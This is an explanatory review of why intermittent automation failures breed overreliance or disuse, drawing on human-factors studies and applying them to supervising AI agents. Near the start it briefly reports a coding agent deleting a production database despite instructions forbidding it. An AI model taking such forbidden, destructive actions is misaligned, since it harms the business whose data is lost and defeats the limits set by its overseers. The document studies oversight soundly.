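# How intermittent AI agent failures distort user trust and supervision

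## What trust, reliance, misuse and disuse mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to change software, manage databases and sort customers' requests. An agent that usually succeeds may still fail occasionally, often without warning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live store of a business's data, despite instructions forbidding it. Supervision, which means watching, checking, approving, interrupting or correcting what an automated system does, is meant to catch such failures.

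Intermittent failure makes an AI agent hard to supervise because it can lead people to trust the agent too much or too little. After seeing an agent succeed two hundred times, a user has little reason to check the next result. But a user who has seen it wreck a project once may stop using it, even for tasks it does better than they do. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described both errors in ships, aircraft and factories long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from that research.

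### Relying too much and too little

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes out, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only the ship's compass and speed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind or current. At 22:25 the next evening the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

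The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours. The GPS receiver had given a series of chirps lasting one second in total, and from then on its small screen showed the codes "DR" and "SOL", meaning dead reckoning and no valid satellite position. The receiver was in the chart room, away from the main console. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots could not reveal the error. An alarm in the autopilot compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but both now used the same compass and speed readings, so they never differed and the alarm never sounded. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the ship's true position at the grounding site, and the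 NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the way.

Evidence from outside the system reached the bridge on the last evening. The chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water dead ahead.

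The NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first in its statement of probable cause, which also included poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. It thought three and a half years of reliable GPS might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources for their position. They had seen the GPS fail before, but only briefly, when the ship's superstructure blocked the signal, and those failures usually made the radar map jump and set off the autopilot's alarm. What the officers had learned from them didn't help them recognize this failure, because it looked like normal operation.

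Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retold the voyage from the crew's side and objected to explanations that blame people for not trying hard enough. The two codes were about a sixth of the size of the position digits they sat between, and no officer had a reason to expect them. The receiver still displayed a position when an officer came to plot one. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that can be shown afterwards to have been available from data that a busy person could have observed in practice. Their argument explains the missed codes well, but a poor display explains less about the final two hours, when lookouts were reporting lights and water that did not belong on the ship's supposed route.

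The opposite error leaves less of a record because missed benefits don't lead to inquiries. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that still supplies much of the field's terminology, Lee and See discuss the Royal Majesty alongside paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. The paper mill case comes from Shoshana Zuboff's field studies of the 1980s. One operator told her they used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable away from "these sights and smells".

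Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, or relying on automation more than its performance warrants. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a system that would have helped. Writers on AI policy often use "misuse" for malicious use, but in the human-factors sense the user means well. Parasuraman and Riley added "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to work with the result, and argued that it encourages both misuse and disuse.

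They traced much disuse to false alarms, which even a good detector can produce when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour in a thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the hours without a fault. In a thousand hours, it will give about one true warning and ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore the true warning too.

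Misuse takes two forms. Complacency is checking an automated system too little, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. Automation bias is an error of judgement in which a person lets the system's output replace or outweigh other evidence. On the Royal Majesty, failing to compare the GPS with Loran-C was complacency, and believing the electronic map over the lookouts was automation bias.

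How much checking is warranted depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the harm avoided by finding it and *c* the effort of checking, then checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. If an agent errs once in a hundred tasks, a check finds 80% of errors, and each error takes ten hours to repair, then a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five minutes. If an error would destroy a thousand hours of work, the limit rises to eight hours. A user who seldom checks is therefore not necessarily complacent. Lee and See report the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that infrequent monitoring can be the best balance between the effort of looking and the likelihood of a fault.

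### Why trust and reliance can part

Lee and See define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a system, or another person, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system to run without doing or checking the work oneself. The most widely used definition of trust when they wrote, from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, was a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Some writers equated trust with the state of being vulnerable.

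Lee and See defined trust as an attitude to separate it from the other influences on reliance. They borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Factors other than trust can affect the later steps. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance. Operators who trust their own skill more than the machine tend to take manual control.

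Experiments support the distinction between trust and reliance. Lee and See describe work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, yet were more likely to reject the automated aid's help. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, although the experimenters had copied the system's performance from the participants' own. People will also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

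Trust and reliance can differ in the same way with AI agents. A programmer may doubt an agent's work but still accept a two-thousand-line change because reading it would take all afternoon. Another may trust the agent entirely but read every line because an employer requires it. The second programmer would report more trust on a questionnaire, despite checking more of the agent's work. So an experiment showing that a failure lowered people's trust ratings does not by itself show that they checked more.

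### Trust that fits the system

How much a person should trust a system depends on what the system can do. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which can lead to disuse.

Calibration alone is a coarse test of trust, so resolution and specificity are used alongside it. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A user who gives a trust rating of seven out of ten to an agent that is right 60% of the time, and eight out of ten to one that is right 99% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a user might trust an agent to write tests but not to alter a database. With high temporal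 specificity, the user's trust would drop when an update made the agent worse and recover after a repair, instead of following the agent's long-run average performance.

When a system fails intermittently, the specificity of trust, or how well it distinguishes between tasks, matters most. If an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and a user gives every task a 95% chance of success, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't help them find the one task in twenty that will fail. They can only check everything, check nothing or check at random. A user who could tell which tasks were risky would catch more failures with less checking, even with the same agent.

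### What supervising an AI agent involves

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, says that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The definition used here is narrower and also requires that the agent work through many steps with limited direction, because the length of the work makes supervision difficult.

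A person can supervise an agent's work at three points. They can approve each step before the agent takes it, which stops a harmful action before it takes effect but becomes less practical as the steps multiply. They can watch the run and interrupt when something looks wrong, which requires attention at the right moment. Or they can review the result, which takes the least effort while the agent is working but comes too late to stop irreversible actions and reveals only errors that leave a trace in the finished product. Many people mix the three. Lee and See note that reliance comes in degrees. A user may, for example, let an agent read files freely but insist on approving every deletion.

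In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default to approve each action. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in a mode that approves actions automatically and blocks some as dangerous. Anthropic supported the change with a test on 1,053 paid developers, which replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while the automatic mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions. The developers may have had less to lose than people working on their own systems. Even so, the result shows how approval can turn into reliance, because a person who clicks "approve" without reading relies on the agent as fully as someone who isn't watching it.

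### Three meanings of "consistent" failure

People often say that they could live with an agent's failures if only the failures were consistent. The word covers three different properties.

An agent's failure rate can be steady over time, as when it gets one invoice in ten wrong this month, just as it did last month. An agent can also have run-to-run consistency, which means it gives the same result whenever it repeats the same task. For example, if it is asked five times to total the same invoice, it makes the same mistake all five times. Or its errors can fall in a class that a user can recognise, as when it misreads handwritten invoices but gets almost all printed ones right. The line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary.

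An agent can have any of these properties without the others. For example, two agents could each succeed on 90% of a fixed set of a hundred tasks. Agent A fails the same ten tasks on every run, while agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on any run. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Their measure of outcome consistency distinguishes the two by taking the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. With enough runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B about 0.64, although both have the same steady failure rate.

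Agent A may still be unpredictable to its user. If its ten failures have nothing visible in common, the user can't tell whether it will fail on a new task, even though it repeats its results perfectly on old ones. By contrast, a user can predict when the handwriting agent will fail, but its failure rate will jump in any week that brings a batch of handwritten invoices.

Experiments on one of these properties therefore do not settle the others. The classic studies of complacency compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability rose and fell. They tested the effect of steadiness over time, but not what happens when users can recognise the risky cases. Studies of simulated industrial plants, reviewed by Lee and See, concern how predictable the errors are. In those studies, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large fault that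 always produced the same error, and operators could come to trust a system with a systematic fault once they had found a way to control around it. They were compensating for a known error, which a steady failure rate alone would not have let them do.

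## Why people monitor steady automation less closely

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that people stop watching a machine whose performance never changes, even when that performance is mediocre. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), they tested this on 40 people in a flight simulation. When participants had other tasks to do at the same time, they caught 82% of the automation's failures if its reliability rose and fell, and 33% if it stayed constant. The result is still the main evidence that steady automation makes people complacent, but later work has cast doubt on part of the explanation.

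### The 1993 experiment

Participants did three jobs at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and monitored four engine gauges with the help of a computer routine. Each gauge's pointer normally wobbled around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at irregular intervals, a pointer began to wobble around another point, which counted as a malfunction.

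When the routine caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge. A correct press immediately returned the pointer to the centre. If the participant did nothing, the gauge reset itself after ten seconds, with no message about the miss.

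Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had described the main experiment a year earlier in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). The 24 participants each worked through twelve ten-minute blocks in four half-hour sessions. For six of them, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5%), and for another six it caught nine (56%). For the remaining twelve, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last two blocks to imitate a total breakdown. They told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

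The constant and alternating groups were equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand in practice. Until the routine broke down completely, it missed an average of four and a half malfunctions per block in both groups, so neither had more failures to find. The groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but from the second block onwards the alternating group caught significantly more malfunctions, and after the fourth block it caught over 80%. The constant group continued to catch few, and did no better on the tracking or fuel tasks. It improved when the routine broke down completely, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

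In a second experiment, the other 16 participants monitored only the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability was constant. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and constant reliability worsened monitoring only when people had other tasks.

On these figures, a person and machine together could be safer when the machine is less reliable. The constant 87.5% routine missed two malfunctions per block, and a person who catches 33% of those lets about 1.3 through. The alternating routine missed an average of 4.5 per block, but a person who catches 82% of those lets about 0.8 through. An alternating routine could fail 3.7 times as often as a constant one before more malfunctions got past both machine and person (0.67 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3.7). But the person would have to find and correct far more faults. The advantage also depends on people still catching 82% when failures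 are much rarer, which the experiment did not test.

### From a first impression to a missed fault

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and each later use that goes the same way strengthens that view. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload make this more likely.

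In the simulation, a participant would decide in the first few minutes that the routine is good enough to leave alone, and with constant reliability nothing in the later blocks would contradict that. Any lapse in tracking shows at once because the target drifts off centre, but neglecting the gauges has no visible effect. The participant would therefore look at the gauges less often, and more failures would run their ten seconds unseen. Since the program does not report these misses, the routine would seem to fail less often than it does. With alternating reliability, repeated ten-minute periods of poor performance would interrupt this process, so the participant would stay undecided about the routine and keep checking the gauges.

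Small changes in how often a person checks the gauges could make a large difference to how many faults they catch. Suppose a person checks at regular intervals and every check reveals any fault present. Checking every 12 seconds will catch about 83% of faults that last ten seconds, while checking every 30 seconds will catch a third of them.

The original experimenters did not report trust ratings, and their informal review of video recordings showed no systematic difference in where people looked. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment in 2004 with 24 new participants, an eye tracker and questions about trust after each session. The people with the constant 87.5% routine again caught the fewest failures, and they left the longest gaps between looks at the gauges. Across the study, longer gaps went with fewer detections (a correlation of −0.57), which supports the part of the explanation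 that links fewer looks to missed faults.

The evidence for a growing commitment to the machine was weaker. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions and did not rise over the sessions. Those with the constant 87.5% routine also tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring, perhaps because they knew the routine was imperfect and suspected they were missing things. This group looked less and less often over the first three blocks, then more often, approaching the rate of the other participants. The fourth block came just after the first questionnaire about trust, which may have reminded them to look. Even so, if commitment strengthens with repetition, it should not have started to weaken after half an hour.

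The trust result should be treated with caution because each condition had only six people, which gave the test about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference. As expected, higher trust ratings went with longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and fewer detections (−0.39). Trust may therefore help explain who monitored badly, although the study could not show that constant reliability raised trust.

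A heavier workload can make people check automation less often even when their trust in it is falling. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust Towards Imperfect Automation* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which a harder tracking task made people look at the automated gauges less often and trust the automation less. If trust alone governed checking, lower trust should have made them look more often.

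*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a similar gap between trust and behaviour in 17 military aviators. They used a later version of the same kind of simulation, with automation they could switch on for any of four tasks. Neither their trust ratings nor the automation's reliability, set at 70% or 90%, predicted how long they left it on. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. The study measured use of the automation, not detection of its failures, and each trial lasted about five minutes, whereas the 1993 effect took about 20 minutes to appear. The results are therefore better evidence of the weak link between trust and reliance than of complacency.

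A better layout did not solve the problem in two studies. In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre, where competing tasks would be less likely to draw people's eyes away from them. Twelve people who were not pilots did the three tasks, half with an automated routine whose reliability stayed at 87.5% and half with one whose reliability alternated. Those with the constant routine still monitored poorly. Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, and the effect remained.

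These results suggest that people can look at a fault and still miss it. This was easy to do because the pointer always wobbled, and a malfunction only changed the point it wobbled around. Someone concentrating on the target could see the pointer without noticing that the centre of its wobble had moved. The assumption that every look reveals a fault was therefore too optimistic, and counting looks will overstate how well a person is monitoring.

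Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays the central role in complacency. They also found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Trained pilots showed much the same pattern as the non-pilots in the original experiment, so inexperience is unlikely to explain it.

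People can also come to rely on automation to direct their attention. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection* (2025), participants in a simulated air traffic control task had one aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and a second that took over more of the work. They were worse at noticing the second aid's failures when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had relied on it to know where to look. One automated aid can help a supervisor catch another's errors, but not if both fail together.

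### How much the level of reliability matters

In the 1993 comparison, the alternating routine, which averaged 72% reliability, was both less steady and less reliable than the constant 87.5% routine. People may have watched it more closely because it failed more often. The constant 56% routine helps separate the two explanations because it was steady but failed often. If steadiness itself causes complacency, the participants who used that routine should have monitored badly too.

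In the original experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in failures caught between people whose automation was a constant 56% reliable and those whose automation was a constant 87.5% reliable. But in Bagheri and Jamieson's replication, the constant 56% group caught significantly more failures than the constant 87.5% group, and about as many as the group with alternating reliability. The constant 56% group did slightly worse than the alternating group in 11 of the 12 blocks, but the difference was too small to be significant with so few participants. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some detail of the procedure differed between the two studies. The 1997 study of the central display cannot settle the disagreement because it had no constant 56% group.

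Bagheri and Jamieson also compared only the blocks in which the routine was 87.5% reliable for both groups. The people with alternating reliability still caught more failures, so the number of failures in the current block does not fully explain the effect. But most of that group's 87.5% blocks followed ten minutes in which the routine had failed seven times, and those recent failures may have kept people alert. The evidence that a long run of good performance weakens monitoring is stronger than the evidence that a constant failure rate does so by itself.

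Other studies also found that reliability matters, but they differ on how much. In 1993, May and colleagues tested a range of reliability levels and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even when reliability was low, however, people caught fewer faults than when they monitored without automation.

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 participants watch several automated displays at once that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants detected failures at about the same rate on all of them. This looks like poor resolution, meaning that people did not adjust their checking to differences in reliability. Detection was worse under high workload, and participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. The 1993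 failures were all misses, which people find harder to notice.

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of diagnostic automation, such as fault detectors and warning systems. They estimated that people perform worse with an aid than without it when its reliability is below about 70%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. This figure often appears in discussions of how reliable automation must be, but it does not mark a point at which people start or stop checking.

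Bartlett and McCarley's results in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* fit that range. People did a yes-or-no detection task with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid did not.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes evidence that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid even when its reliability falls below about 75% and they would do better to ignore it. Whether they do can depend on how obvious the errors are and on workload, because busy people have less capacity to do the job themselves. The reliability below which an aid stops helping also depends on how well the person would perform alone, so an aid that is 80% reliable may help a novice and hinder an expert.

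The 70% figure is also a poor guide to AI agents because the success rate expected from guessing depends on the task. When there are two equally likely answers, guessing is right half the time, so an aid that is right 70% of the time is not far above chance. Guessing would almost never produce a working program, so a coding agent that produces one 60% of the time is far better than chance. Such an agent may well be worth using if a failed attempt is harmless and checking takes much less time than writing the program.

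### Changing failure rates and unpredictable failures

Individual failures were no less predictable in the alternating condition than in the constant one. In both, malfunctions came at irregular moments, the green light stayed on when the routine missed one, and participants had no cue to which ones it would miss. The alternating condition differed only in that the number of failures per block changed on a regular schedule. A participant who worked out that schedule could have predicted which blocks would have more failures, and so could have anticipated failures better than a participant with a constant routine.

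The experiment therefore tested the effect of a steady failure rate over time, not of consistent results from run to run or errors confined to recognisable kinds of task. An AI agent that fails a random tenth of its tasks every month would belong in the constant condition, however erratic it seemed to its user. So the result gives no reason to expect that making an agent's errors more random would keep people alert.

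The failure rates also limit how far the experiment's results apply to products that people would choose to use. The better constant routine failed once every five minutes on average, and the alternating routine failed about once every 86 seconds in its bad periods. By contrast, the officers of the Royal Majesty had used their GPS for three and a half years. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could also limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they had no data at that level. Later experiments built around a single failure test this idea more directly.

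Even at 87.5% reliability, each score rests on little data. Before the breakdown, the automation failed twice in each ten-minute block, so a participant could score only 0%, 50% or 100% in a block. A low score also does not prove complacency, because someone doing several tasks at once will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible.

Most changes in a real system's reliability would also be harder to notice than a jump from two failures to seven. Recent research examines gradual or hidden changes. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used automated aids. The aids' reliability began at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell, without warning, by five or ten percentage points.

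A drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% makes errors 50% more common, yet a user could easily miss it. Over 100 cases, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 15, but if errors are independent, the first figure would vary by about three in either direction by chance (one standard deviation). Over 20 cases, the expected difference is one error. If an update made an AI agent a few percentage points less accurate, its users would get much less warning than participants in the alternating condition got each time the routine began a ten-minute period of low reliability.

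## Why supervisors miss very rare failures

Even the steadier and better routine in the 1993 experiment failed about once every five minutes, whereas a person who supervises a good system may wait weeks for a failure. Researchers have imitated such rare failures by having automation fail only once in a whole session. In several of these experiments, about half of the participants missed the failure or did nothing about it.

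### Experiments with a single failure

In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman used the same kind of flight simulation, but the routine that monitored the gauges failed only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. About half of the participants doing all three tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late. A late failure follows a longer run of good performance, but people are also more tired by then, so the timing alone does not show that the good record made them careless.

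Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the test over several sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and had to catch a single automation failure across three sessions. They monitored much worse when the automation was realistically reliable, and their performance fell further as they gained experience with the system. They also did worse when the displays took more thought to read.

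In both studies, trust rose with reliability while monitoring got worse. Bagheri and Jamieson's small replication had been unable to establish this pattern. Bailey (2004) found in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were also poorer monitors. Trust may have caused the neglect, but greater reliability could also have raised trust and reduced checking separately.

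Experienced professionals can also miss rare failures. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The simulation followed a proposal called Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed, and controllers would step in only if aircraft came closer than a set distance. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it, so the conflict was not simply too hard to see.

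In 1999 the psychologist Dick de Waard and three colleagues put 20 drivers in a simulator of an automated highway, where cars travel in close convoys under computer control. At one point the system failed to slow the car, and the driver had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimetres behind another vehicle. De Waard recalls in *Automatisch rijden*, a later lecture on automated driving, that half of the drivers did not respond at all. With only 20 drivers in the study, the true share who would not respond could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

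Some of these drivers may have noticed the gap closing and expected the car to deal with it, since the participants later rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment. In a separate simulator experiment, the US highway agency FHWA placed each driver fourth in a convoy of five cars that had to brake as hard as possible. Some cars had an audible alarm, some braked automatically, and some did both. Only both together helped drivers avoid a crash, and without the alarm about half of them took too long to react. That experiment tested an emergency on the road rather than a breakdown of the automation, but drivers still had to realise in time that the car would not cope alone.

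Each participant in a single-failure experiment either catches or misses the one failure. Researchers can therefore estimate what share of people will miss a first failure, but not how often the same person would miss a second or third. They also cannot tell how much of the miss rate is due to failures being rare and how much is due to participants not yet having seen what a failure looks like.

### The lumberjack effect

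The damage a missed failure does depends partly on the degree of automation, which is how much of the job the automation had taken over. It is low when a machine only gathers or highlights information, and high when the machine chooses what to do and does it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. In this trade-off, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload as long as the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

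The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which members of the same group ranked the degrees of automation within each of 18 experiments and correlated the ranks with people's performance. More automation went with better performance in routine work (an average correlation of 0.51) but worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). The trade-off was sharpest in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that chose the action. People who still have to choose the action keep track of the situation, which helps them take over when the automation fails.

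These figures show the direction of the effects but not how large they are. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the meta-analysis counted only whether a difference was statistically significant. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most participants were students.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent and much larger test, in which 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. Over three half-hour scenarios, there were 30 conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come too close. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to decide which were conflicts. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher.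 Both versions missed the same six conflicts.

The students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The students with the simpler version were more involved, but they also intervened more often when there was no conflict.

Contrary to the usual account of complacency, when a student's trust rose above their own average, they became more likely to fix the next conflict the automation missed. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have reflected a better understanding of what the automation would do. Their earlier experiment had linked rising trust to slower responses, but the new one did not reproduce that link. Heavier workload was a clearer warning sign. Each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, on a ten-point scale, was associated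 with lower odds of fixing a missed conflict.

Researchers still dispute whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory data cannot predict how people will perform in them. They tested professional crews in a nuclear control-room simulation, with software that helped run test procedures at several levels of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and on one measure it improved their understanding of the situation. They concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

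Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulation a valve stuck while the software kept working, and software built to help with faults might well help with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings of feeling out of touch with the process did fit the lumberjack pattern. The first objection is the strongest, because a supervisor of automation needs to know what happens when the automation itself fails. But this objection only means that the effect is untested in that control room, and doesn't show that the effect exists there.

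Studies conflict on whether people notice failures better when they control a system or when they watch it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with zero visibility. The pilots missed some failures on the axis they were flying by hand, but none on the axis under automatic control. Using a simpler task in which people tracked a moving target, Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that those who were steering noticed changes in the system faster than those who were watching.

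The engineer William Rouse proposed in 1981 that both results could be right. Doing the job by hand helps people notice a failure if the work gives them clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Otherwise it just keeps them busy. Having people do more of the work therefore doesn't reliably make the automation's failures easier to catch.

### Missing what seldom appears

A person can check every output and still miss many of the rare errors. Psychologists know this from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

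People seem to miss rare targets for two reasons. When they seldom find anything, they give up sooner on each image, so they are less likely to reach the target. They also come to expect that nothing is there and need stronger evidence before they report a target, even when they are looking straight at it. More time would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Some of the misses may come from pressing the wrong button. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. This suggested that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and realised their mistake just too late. Wolfe's group later found that with harder images, many misses remained even when people could correct themselves.

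Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted breast X-rays with known results into the normal work of a screening clinic, where few patients have cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same X-rays in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had good reason to take the clinical cases seriously.

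Adding reviewers may help less than it appears to. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on people who label data for AI systems that look for rare events, such as abnormal blood cells. According to the paper, labellers who see the same low rate of positive cases tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers does not cancel the errors. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors will get past all three. If rarity leads them to overlook the same errors, the figure stays near 30%.

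The experiment tested whether an organisation can change people's behaviour by altering how often positives appear in practice cases with feedback, without changing the real cases. The idea is promising for supervising AI, but the participants were labelling data for an AI system, not looking for errors in its output.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. About a quarter of their judgements concerned planted errors, so the study shows that experts can miss more than half of an AI system's errors even when errors are common. It does not show whether rarer errors are harder to catch. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI rating was wrong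 and in 17% when it was right.

The same figures show why people who check a very good system might become reluctant to object. If a quarter of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 44% of errors and objects to 10% of correct outputs, about 59% of the reviewer's objections will be right. If only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, about 2% will be. Nearly every objection would then lead to wasted work, and a reviewer who responded by objecting less often would miss more real errors. No experiment in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how rare an AI agent's errors are and measured how many its users miss, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown.

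### Learning the odds from a clean record

To decide whether to check a system's work, people need some idea of how often it fails. Most users learn this from experience rather than from a published failure rate, and experience is a poor guide to rare events.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed that people who learn from experience can act as if a rare loss matters less than its true probability warrants, which psychologists call underweighting. In one choice, people could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. When the experimenters told people the odds, 36% chose the gamble. Another group did not see the odds and instead pressed buttons to sample the outcomes for as long as they liked before choosing, and 72% of that group chose the gamble.

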